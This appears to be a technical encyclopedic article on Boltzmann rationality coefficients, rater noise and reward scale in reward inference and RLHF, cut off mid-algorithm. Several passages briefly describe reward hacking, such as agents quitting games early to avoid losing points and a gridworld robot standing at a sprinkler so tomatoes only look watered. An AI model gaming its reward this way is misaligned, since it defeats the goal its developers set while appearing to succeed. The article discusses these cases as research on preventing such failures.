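# Boltzmann rationality coefficients and systematic rater biases in reward inference

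## How rewards are inferred from choices, and what the rationality coefficient is

Reward inference is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's choices to estimate what they want. A person, called a rater, might mark the better of two chatbot answers or guide a robot arm through a task by hand. A learning program then infers a reward, which is a number for how good the rater considers an outcome. Because raters make mistakes, the program also needs a rater model, an assumption about how a rater's reward leads to their choices. The most common rater model assumes that raters pick better options more often than worse ones, and the rationality coefficient, β, sets how much more often. Choices are random when β = 0 and free of error when β is infinite.

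### Why anyone infers a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a reward signal to tell good behaviour from bad. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and simple formulas often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anybody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases where this happened, including agents that collected intermediate rewards but never reached the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

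One way around the problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses recordings of a person doing the task to search for a reward that would explain their behaviour. This is little use when the person can't do the task, for example because the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

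Comparisons are easier for raters. In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that seems hard to specify with a formula.

Language-model developers adopted this method. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and then to imitate answers that people wrote. Raters then see a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one of their examples, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. The rater preferred an answer that named Cyril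 Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source over the answer "Jacob Zuma".

To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the reward, for each prompt and answer. For each comparison, training subtracts the other answer's reward from the preferred answer's, converts this reward gap into a probability that the rater would prefer that answer, and adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of that probability. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model towards answers with high reward. A penalty keeps it close to the starting model, since it could otherwise drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the learned reward.

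### The Boltzmann choice rule

β belongs in the step that turns gaps into probabilities. For a rater who chooses from a set of options, the Boltzmann choice rule gives option c the probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. With only two options, A and B, dividing top and bottom by exp(β·r(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

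The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by that of choosing B, then equal β times the reward gap. For a gap of 1:

| β | Temperature (1/β) | Probability of choosing the better option | Odds | Average reward lost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.05 |

Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns against reading a single reward score as the probability that an answer is correct. Choices alone also cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) removes this ambiguity by fixing the scale in advance.

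The two-option rule with β = 1 is the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it in 1928 for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the version for many options from an axiom, which implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available.

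Papers on language models usually leave β out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Kaufmann and colleagues describe that as the common default. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each rater a separate β in an appendix but fixes them all at 1 in the main analysis. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), when β does appear, the standard practice is to treat it as one fixed measure of the overall noise in the feedback.

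Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the rule fits many kinds of feedback besides comparisons, once the modeller specifies which options the person was choosing from and what each option means in terms of the robot's behaviour. A demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that the person could have shown. Switching a robot off is a choice between the robot staying where it is and carrying on. But the modeller has to guess these sets of options, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

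### Two justifications

Why an exponential, when plenty of other curves rise with the reward gap? One answer starts from errors of perception.

1. The rater perceives each option's reward with an error added: r(A) + e(A) for one option and r(B) + e(B) for the other.
2. The errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, whose width depends on a scale τ.
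3. The rater picks whichever option seems better. A therefore wins whenever e(B) − e(A) is smaller than r(A) − r(B).
4. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution. The probability that it falls below a value x is 1/(1 + exp(−x/τ)).
5. Putting the reward gap in place of x gives the two-option rule, with β = 1/τ.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) sets the model up this way and, as most people do, sets τ to 1. The Gumbel distribution has a rationale from psychology, which Hamilton and colleagues credit to a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh. If a sensation is the strongest of many small stimuli, extreme value theory leads to a Gumbel distribution for most ordinary kinds of stimulus. If it is their average, the errors are Gaussian, which gives a different model, proposed by Louis Thurstone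 in 1927. The two models usually give very similar fits in practice, so much of the preference for Gumbel errors comes from the simplicity of the formula. The assumption that errors are independent matters more. It treats each mistake as unrelated to the others, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that human errors are often systematic.

Jeon and colleagues argue from ignorance instead. They begin with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice: they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a rater's choices earn, on average, a reward that falls short of the best available by an amount ε. Countless patterns of choice have that average. The principle of maximum entropy tells the modeller to pick the most spread-out pattern among them, the one with the largest value of −Σ p(c) log p(c), because any other would build in information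 that the modeller doesn't have. Solving this problem with a Lagrange multiplier β on the average-reward constraint gives

log p(c) = β·r(c) + constant,

and taking exponentials of both sides gives the Boltzmann rule. Exactly one β matches each ε, and the smaller the shortfall, the larger the β. The last column of the table shows ε for two options with a gap of 1: a rater with β = 1 takes the worse option 27% of the time and so loses 0.27 per choice. At ε = 0.5 the rater is tossing a coin and β is 0. Larger shortfalls need a negative β, which describes someone who tends to choose the worse option.

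Jeon and colleagues conclude from this that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. A person who always takes the first option above some threshold may well have the same average shortfall as a Boltzmann rater but make quite different choices. The derivation supports the narrower claim that a modeller who knows only the size of a rater's shortfall should use the Boltzmann rule. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce doubted that maximum entropy applied to human choice.

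The rule's predicted error rate falls to zero as the gap in reward between the options grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%. The rule also handles near-duplicate options poorly. If a rater chooses between two equally good routes, it predicts an even split. Adding a third route that barely differs from the second lowers the first route's predicted share from a half to a third, though the rater's real alternatives have hardly changed. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a two-stage model by Bobu and others that accounts for similarity and captured human choices better than the standard rule.

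### Maximum likelihood and the posterior

Given a rater model, two standard methods infer a reward from recorded choices. One is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward that makes those choices most probable. If raters prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting reward gap at β = 1 is log(73/27), or about 1. Training a reward model does the same for thousands of answers at once.

The method gives no finite estimate if A wins all 100 comparisons, because a larger gap always fits slightly better. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite estimates: for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Reward models for real tasks rarely have data that complete, so developers add other constraints. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, penalised large network weights.

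The Bayesian alternative assigns a probability to every candidate reward. The learner starts with a prior, its probabilities before seeing any choices, and multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the posterior. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to A being better by 1 and B being better by 1, and a rater with β = 1 chooses A. The posterior probability that A is better is then 73%. If the rater chooses A twice more, it rises to 95%. A posterior shows how much doubt remains, which a single best-fitting reward does not. Calculating it exactly is often intractable when the candidates are all the functions that a neural network can represent, so researchers approximate it or use maximum likelihood instead.

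### Choices that unfold over time

A demonstration is a sequence of decisions. The state is the situation at a given step, such as a robot's position in a room. An action moves the robot to a new state and earns a reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, we add up the rewards each one earns, multiplying each reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. Planning means working out which action now leads to the highest discounted total.

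For actions, the Boltzmann rule replaces an option's immediate reward with the discounted total that the rater can expect after taking that action and acting optimally from then on. Inferring rewards this way therefore requires an assumption about the rater's foresight as well as the rater's noise. Comparisons of clips also involve such an assumption. Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards within each clip without discounting, and they note that this treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen, which is probably harmless in a two-second clip.

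Language-model training mostly avoids the issue of discounting. Liu and colleagues explain that many methods treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, so there is no later step to discount.

### Two numbers that resemble β

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that has a β of its own. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. For each comparison, training minimises

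−log(1/(1 + exp(−β·m))),

where m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, in log-probability, relative to the starting model. The expression has the same shape as the two-option Boltzmann rule, but its β has a different origin. It is the weight on the penalty for leaving the starting model, a penalty that developers measure as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. In principle a high value holds the model close to where it began. It says nothing about how careful the raters were, because Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model with the rationality coefficient fixed, invisibly, at 1.

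*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) restores the missing quantity, the scale s of the raters' noise (their temperature). DPO's β then equals λ/s, where λ is the weight on the KL penalty. With λ = 0.1, β is 0.1 for raters at temperature 1 and 0.05 for raters at temperature 2. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 could therefore mean either halving the weight on the KL penalty or assuming the raters are twice as noisy, and the training run would be identical.

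In practice, DPO's β does not reliably control how close the model stays to its starting point, because it also scales the size of each training step. When Kruzhilov trained a small Qwen model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the model moved furthest from its starting point at β = 0.002, less at 0.01, and hardly at all at very small values.

Papers use the same terms and symbols for different quantities, which makes them easy to confuse. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback* calls the rationality coefficient an inverse temperature, while *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses "temperature/inverse-temperature parameter" for the KL weight. Dong and colleagues use τ for the raters' noise, and Liu and colleagues use it for the KL weight.

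Temperature has a third meaning, which chatbot users may know. A language model gives every possible next token a score and draws one with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the sampling temperature. This is the Boltzmann rule with T in place of 1/β. But T controls how the trained model picks tokens, and whoever runs the model can change it between requests without changing the reward inferred from raters' choices.

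## How the coefficient sets the scale and the confidence of the learned reward

Suppose a rater prefers A to B in 8 comparisons out of 10. The odds are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are log 4, or 1.39. Under the Boltzmann rule the log-odds equal β times the reward gap, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is 1.39/β. The inferred gap is 1.39 if the learner assumes β = 1, 0.69 if it assumes β = 2, and 2.77 if it assumes β = 0.5. All three learners predict that the rater will choose A 80% of the time, so further comparisons of A and B can't show which β is right.

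With any number of options, doubling the assumed β halves the difference in learned reward between every pair and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Demonstrations have the same ambiguity, because doubling all the rewards also doubles the discounted total that a person can expect from each action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when the learner knows β, the discount factor γ and the way actions lead to new states, the complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational person determines the reward up to two kinds of change. Potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where Φ assigns a number to every state. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. Neither amounts to doubling every reward, so the scale comes entirely from the assumed β.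 *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) had already reached the same result.

If β is unknown, the learner can estimate it separately and divide the fitted values, which equal β × reward, by that estimate to get the reward. An appendix to *Eliciting Truthful Feedback* does this. Errors in the estimate have lopsided effects. An estimate twice the true β halves every reward gap, while one a tenth of the true β makes every gap ten times too large.

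### From choices to confidence

β has a different effect when the learner has a fixed idea of how large the gap is. Return to the two equally likely hypotheses from the Bayesian example, "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", but let the rater choose A twice and B once. Write p for the probability that the rater picks the better option, which is 1/(1 + exp(−β)).

1. If A is better, the probability of these three choices is p²(1 − p).
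2. If B is better, it is p(1 − p)².
3. The ratio of the two is p/(1 − p), which equals exp(β).
4. The posterior probability that A is better is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−β)).

That comes to 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5, from the same three choices. A higher β made the inferred gap smaller in the earlier example, but here both hypotheses fix the gap at 1, so a higher β can only make the learner more confident.

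The posterior log-odds in this example are β times A's lead in choices, so one choice at β = 5 counts as much as five choices at β = 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies β with the expected reliability of each comparison, which effectively gives the comparisons different weights.

The 99.3% figure doesn't show that the assumed β may be wrong. If A really is better by 1, a rater with β = 5 would make exactly one mistake in three choices only 2% of the time, against 43% for a rater with β = 1. The split vote is therefore decent evidence against β = 5. But a learner with a fixed β only compares the two reward hypotheses with each other, so it can't detect that both fit badly.

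### Is it worse to overestimate β?

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, a paper that the AAAI conference published in 2023, advise a learner that is unsure of β to err on the low side. They support this with three propositions:

- **Proposition 1.** If the rater never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes.
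- **Proposition 2.** The learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior. As β tends to infinity, the posterior rules out every reward under which the rater's choice was not the best one.
- **Proposition 3.** If the rater makes a mistake that loses an amount d of reward, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The proof shows that it is at most exp(−β·d).

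Together these would mean that assuming a low β does no harm if the rater is perfect, but that with a high β, a single rating error can nearly rule out the true reward.

Proposition 1 is false as stated. Its proof treats the likelihood as exp(β·r(choice)) and omits the denominator, which sums over all the options. If a rater always picks A over B, a reward gap of 2 fits those choices better than the true gap of 1. The claim still fails if the overall size of the rewards is fixed. Suppose A is a step on a red tile and B a step on a blue one, with true rewards of 1 for red and 0 for blue. Rewards of 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue have the same sum of squares, but their gap is 1.41, which fits the choices better at every β above 0. A low β can still work well with varied data. At very low β, the best-fitting reward is the one with the largest total gap in favour of the options the rater chose,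 and that reward has the right proportions if the comparisons cover the features evenly in all directions.

The other two propositions need smaller corrections. Proposition 2 depends on a uniform prior. If a learner initially gives B a 90% chance of being better and then observes one choice of A, it becomes less certain as β rises from 0 to 2.2, with the probability of B falling from 90% to 50%. In Proposition 3, the exponential decline applies to the upper bound on the likelihood, and the likelihood itself can rise before it falls. For example, if three options have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the rater picks the one worth 0.9, the probability of that choice under the true reward rises from 33% at β = 0 to 40% at β = 1, but is down to 12% at β = 20.

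None of this shows which of the two errors is worse, and a small example suggests that either can be. In it, the earlier learner, which must decide whether A or B is better by 1, can also choose a compromise that is always 0.2 worse than the better option. The compromise is the right choice when the chance of picking the wrong option exceeds 20%.

After a single choice for A, a learner that assumes β = 5 takes A. If the true β is 1, its expected loss is 0.27, which is 0.07 more than with the compromise. A learner that assumes β = 1 takes the compromise. If the true β is 5, its expected loss is 0.19 more than with A, so underestimating β is the worse error in this example.

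With three choices the order reverses. The average loss over all outcomes is 0.041 from overestimating β and 0.004 from underestimating it. Both learners pick the same option when all three choices match, so they act differently only when the choices conflict. That happens 59% of the time with a noisy rater whose true β is 1, and 2% of the time with a careful rater whose true β is 5. This difference seems a better argument for Ghosal and colleagues' advice than their propositions, though it doesn't make the advice a general rule.

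### What the simulations found

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the advice in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours. The learner had to infer the reward for each colour. It considered 1,000 candidate sets of four rewards, each scaled so that the squares of its four rewards added up to 1, so a wrong β could not simply change the scale. The simulated rater followed the Boltzmann rule exactly and gave either five demonstrations, five comparisons of two routes, or five emergency stops, in which the rater chooses when to halt the agent.

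The experiment compared three learners. The default learner assumed β = 1, the fitted one estimated β from calibration tasks, and the oracle used the true value. Each planned a route using its posterior mean reward, the average of the candidate rewards weighted by their posterior probabilities. The measure was regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that its plan missed.

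When the rater was much noisier than β = 1, the default learner had clearly higher regret than the other two, whose regret was almost the same. When the rater was more careful than β = 1, all three had similar regret. The pattern was similar for raters who undervalue the future. Lowering the assumed β to 0.5 brought the default learner closer to the oracle, and raising it to 5 made the learner worse.

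Regret, however, does not capture all the harm of underestimating β. When the default learner underestimated β, it did worse than the others on the squared error of the inferred rewards. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour unchanged. Shrinkage of the estimates towards zero probably contributes too. In the example with two choices for A and one for B, the posterior mean of the gap is 0.99 at β = 5, 0.46 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0.1. A planner picks A in all three cases because the sign is right, even though the estimated gap shrinks. A learner with a low β also needs more feedback to become confident. A single choice gives 99.3% confidence at β = 5, while at β = 1 that takes a lead of five choices.

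Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues partly confirm the asymmetry in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They generated gridworld demonstrations at four values of β, from random to optimal behaviour, and trained their Bayesian method on each set with each of the four as the assumed value. They measured how far the learner's probability of taking the best action differed from the demonstrator's. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one. With more demonstrations, assuming the correct β mattered more, though a slight underestimate still looked better than an overestimate. The different inference method makes this useful independent evidence, but the demonstrators were again simulated and Boltzmann-rational.

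An overestimate can also be fairly harmless, depending on where the learner uses it. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a method that selects both the conversations to compare and the raters to ask. One of its simulations added a random amount of up to 3 to every rater's β, but only in the selection step, and the quality of the reward estimates stayed stable.

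### Fixed priors and perfectly consistent choices

Many learners constrain the gap without fixing it, using a prior or a regularizer (a penalty in training that discourages large values). Both have their own scale. The table shows the gap inferred for the rater who chooses A 80% of the time, with and without a penalty of half the squared gap. This penalty is equivalent to a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 1.

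| Assumed β | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty, 10 comparisons | Gap with penalty, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.29 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

A low β inflates the gap when there is no penalty, but shrinks it when there is a penalty and only ten comparisons, because each choice then has too little influence to overcome the penalty. More data slowly undoes the shrinkage.

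Changing β can also change the ranking of options. Suppose A has beaten a reference option in all 4 of its comparisons, and C has beaten the same option in 14 out of 20. With the penalty, the learned rewards at β = 1 are 1.04 for A and 0.69 for C. At β = 0.1, they are 0.20 for A and 0.38 for C, so C ranks higher. A low β favours the option with the larger margin of wins over losses, while a higher β gives more weight to the share of comparisons won. With unlimited data on every pair, a wrong β would not change the ordering of policies, but real datasets compare some options far more often than others.

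Choosing the scale of a prior therefore requires some knowledge of the rewards. Bajgar and colleagues initially set the standard deviation of their prior to 50 for a spacecraft-landing game and to 1 for a driving simulator, to roughly match the size of the rewards in each.

Dropping the penalty isn't a good option either, because perfectly consistent choices then have no finite best fit. If A wins all 10 comparisons, the probability of the data is 94% when β times the gap is 5 and 99.95% when it is 10, and it keeps rising as the product grows. The same happens whenever some reward ranks every chosen option above the rejected one, since doubling that reward always improves the fit. Comparisons show the size of a gap only through the rater's mistakes, so a rater who never makes any reveals the order of the options but not how far apart their rewards are.

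*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) runs into this problem because it ranks answers using sets of comparisons that can't contradict one another. It adds a penalty on squared rewards to keep the estimates finite. Heavier penalties made the results worse, and lighter ones made little difference. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the drift towards predicted probabilities of 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, and proves that its penalty restores a finite optimum.

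Results on real preference datasets look consistent with such a drift. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. The average gap in learned reward ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, gaps of that size imply preference probabilities above 99.9%, yet the models ordered only 74% to 82% of test pairs correctly.

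Choosing better pairs to compare might help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends pairs that are fairly close in reward, since the log-odds diverge as the predicted probability nears 1. But close pairs are the hardest to put in order. When Pukdee and colleagues spaced the values of a synthetic reward evenly without changing the order of the options, accuracy rose substantially, most of all when there were few comparisons.

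### Adding rewards from different sources

Scale also matters when a system adds up rewards that it learned separately. If one rater prefers A by 1 and has a β of 2, while another prefers B by 1.5 and has a β of 0.5, then B is better by 0.5 in total. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers a gap of 2 for the first rater and 0.75 for the second. It concludes that A is better by 1.25 because it gives more weight to the more consistent rater.

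One of the sources may be a hand-written reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from such a reward and adds a correction learned from comparisons. In the paper's gridworld, a robot should water tomatoes, but the hand-written function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, from where the tomatoes only look watered. The correction has to be in the same units as the hand-written reward. If raters are noisier than the learner assumes, the learner infers reward gaps that are too small, and the correction shrinks the total reward wherever it has comparisons to learn from. Elsewhere the hand-written reward may keep its original size.

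They tested noisier raters in this gridworld by simulating choices at temperatures of 1, 1.1 and 2. A rater who labels a given pair correctly 90% of the time at temperature 1 does so 75% of the time at temperature 2. The method worked as well at 1.1 as at 1, and worse at 2. A 10% error in β appears harmless in this one small environment. The drop at 2 is harder to interpret, because noisier labels carry less information even for a learner that knows the temperature, and the test had no such learner for comparison.

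### Training a policy under a penalty

Scale matters again when developers tune a language model under the KL penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) writes the objective as the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. For one prompt, with π₀ as the starting policy, training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y)·[r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

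where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and setting the derivative to zero, gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/λ + constant,

so the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ). An answer that the starting policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Read in the other direction, the formula recovers the reward from the policy, as λ log(π/π₀) plus a constant. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) credits this observation to Rafailov and colleagues, who built DPO on it.

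The reward's scale now changes what the model does. For the same 8-in-10 rater, with λ = 1 and a starting policy that gives A and B equally often, an assumed β of 1 produces a gap of 1.39 and a trained policy that gives A 80% of the time. That share falls to 67% at β = 2 and rises to 94% at β = 0.5. The odds depend only on the product of β and λ, so doubling the assumed β has the same effect as doubling the penalty. This agrees with Kruzhilov's formula for DPO's β.

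The advice to err on the low side looks doubtful here. Underestimating β inflates the learned reward, so the penalty protects less against flaws in that reward. Overestimating β keeps the model closer to where it started.

Developers can cancel the error by adjusting λ, provided that β is wrong by the same factor for all the data. They often vary λ anyway. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) does so to trace how reward trades off against distance from the starting policy. But the right λ can be hard to find without knowing the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched KL weights from 0.00005 to 0.005 in a traffic simulation and judged the results by the true reward, which a developer working with real raters would not have. No single λ can correct a reward learned from several raters if the learner got their β values wrong by different factors.

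Some training methods, such as *DAPO* (2025), avoid this issue. DAPO trains models on long chains of reasoning and gives checkable answers a reward of 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Because it drops the KL penalty, multiplying those rewards by ten would leave the best policy unchanged.

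## Estimating the rationality of each rater

Ana, a rater, sees two pairs of answers many times each. She picks the better answer 90% of the time in pair 1 and 75% of the time in pair 2. Her log-odds are 2.20 and 1.10, so the reward gap is twice as large in pair 1. But Ana's β is not identifiable from her comparisons alone, however many she makes, because they can't separate β from the scale of the rewards.

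Adding a second rater helps, provided both raters have the same reward. Ben judges the same pairs and picks the better answer 75% and 63% of the time.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% (log-odds 2.20) | 75% (1.10) |
| Ben | 75% (1.10) | 63% (0.53) |
| Ben's log-odds divided by Ana's | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Both raters pooled | 82.5% (1.55) | 69% (0.80) |

Dividing Ben's log-odds by Ana's for the same pair cancels the reward gap and leaves the ratio of their βs. Ben's β is about half of Ana's, but the actual values could be 1 and 2 or 10 and 20. One pair gives the ratio, and the other checks the assumptions. If the ratio were 0.5 in one pair and 3 in the other, Ana and Ben could not both be Boltzmann raters with fixed βs and a shared reward.

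Raters don't have to judge identical pairs, as long as their comparisons are connected through shared items. Suppose pair 1 is A against B and pair 2 is B against C. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps in those two pairs, so Ana's log-odds for A over C would be 3.30. If Ben compares only A and C, and picks A 84% of the time, his log-odds are 1.65, again half of Ana's.

### Treating all raters alike

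A learner that pools Ana's and Ben's choices infers that the gap in pair 1 is 1.9 times as large as in pair 2, which is close to the truth. Pooling distorts this ratio more when raters differ more. Suppose half the choices come from a rater with β = 1 and half from someone who tosses a coin. For gaps of 1 and 4, the better option wins 62% and 74% of the pooled comparisons. A Bradley–Terry learner infers that the larger gap is 2.2 times the smaller one, instead of 4 times. However large the gap, the better option can't win more than 75% of the pooled comparisons, because the coin-tosser picks the worse option half the time.

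Pooling can also reverse the order of options if different raters judge them. Suppose the reward of A is 1 higher than that of a reference option, and the reward of C is 2 higher. A rater with β = 3 compares only A with the reference and prefers A 95% of the time. A rater with β = 1 compares only C with the reference and prefers C 88% of the time. With β set to 1 for both, the learner infers gaps of 3 and 2 and ranks A above C. The learner can't correct this by estimating the ratio of the βs from these choices, because no chain of comparisons links the gaps that the two raters judged.

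### Calibration tasks

The most direct way to measure β is to remove the unknown reward. In a calibration task, the experimenter tells the rater what to aim for, for example that red tiles are worth 1 and blue tiles 0, and records the rater's choices. Ghosal and colleagues pick the β that makes those choices most probable. For a single choice c, the log-likelihood is

β·r(c) − log Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

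where r is the known reward and the sum runs over all the options. Adding this up over all the choices and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives a simple condition: at the best-fitting β, the average reward that the Boltzmann rule predicts equals the average reward the rater actually earned. For a rater who picks the better of two options in 15 out of 20 comparisons with a gap of 1, the estimate is log(15/5), or 1.10.

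Ghosal and colleagues used four randomly chosen calibration rewards with five queries each, which also makes 20 queries. That is few if the queries are comparisons. The estimate of 1.10 has a standard error of about 0.5, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. A demonstration gives more information than a comparison because it contains many choices.

The precision of the estimate also depends on how difficult the questions are. For a rater whose true β is 1, the standard error after 20 comparisons is about 0.50 with gaps of 1 and 0.34 with gaps of 2.4. Gaps wider than 2.4 make the estimate worse. If every gap is 6, the rater has a 95% chance of answering all 20 questions correctly, and a perfect score has no finite best-fitting β. The most informative questions are those the rater gets right about 92% of the time. Even with these, the rater gets a perfect score in 18% of cases, so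 a learner with so little data also needs a prior on β.

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on seven people, aged 21 to 58, in a gridworld. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. For each reward, the learner fitted β to the person's data from the other four, then tried to infer that reward. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using slippery controls, and a fitted β gave better results than β = 1 on these. The comparisons were easy and people answered them almost perfectly, so fitting made little difference. Fitting β was particularly helpful when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

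Besides having a small sample, the study tested only assigned goals, because the experimenters needed to know all five rewards to measure the learner's errors. The results suggest that β carries over from one assigned goal to another, but in practice a learner needs it to carry over from an assigned goal to the person's own preferences. Someone might make mistakes in a calibration task because they forgot which colour was worth more, which wouldn't happen with their own tastes. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to "incept" a reward into someone's head, though they cite a driving-simulator study in which calibration worked well.

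One way around this is to use money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback* considers households that a grid operator pays to shift their electricity use. To measure a household's β, the operator offers it the same schedule at two different payments. The log-odds of choosing the larger payment equal β times the difference in payment, which is known. This test seems too easy, because almost anyone will pick the larger payment, even if they are unsure which schedules they prefer. The paper notes that different schedules would also work in principle. Suppose a household prefers schedule A to B 75% of the time, but is evenly split once the operator adds one euro to B. The log-odds of choosing A have fallen by 1.10, so β is 1.10 per euro, and A is worth one euro more than B to the household.

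### Estimating rewards and reliability together

Crowdsourcing platforms also use calibration questions, called gold-standard questions. These cost money and require someone who knows the right answers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that estimate the rewards and the raters' reliability from the same comparisons.

An early one is Crowd-BT, which Chen and others published in 2013. It gives each rater a number η between 0 and 1. The rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability η and its exact reverse with probability 1 − η:

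P(A over B) = η/(1 + exp(−g)) + (1 − η)/(1 + exp(g)),

where g is the reward of A minus that of B. At η = 0.5 the choice is random. This is a different kind of unreliability from a low β. A rater with η = 0.9 picks the better option 68% of the time when the gap is 1 and 90% of the time when it is 6. A Boltzmann rater who matched the 68% would get the easy question right 99% of the time. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who sometimes click carelessly, and β suits people who struggle with close calls. Crowd-BT also needs gold-standard questions to set its starting values.

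In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata and colleagues (2024) used the Boltzmann rule instead. If raters share a reward, their method identifies the ratios between the raters' βs without calibration data. In tests on advice about which actions to take, it outperformed methods that assume all raters are equally rational.

Shejole and colleagues also use the Boltzmann rule. Their algorithm starts from a guess at every reward and every β and then improves the guess in rounds:

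1. For each comparison, multiply the rater's β by d, the current estimate of how much better the chosen option is than the rejected one. Call the result m, and give the comparison the weight w = tanh(m/2)/(2m).
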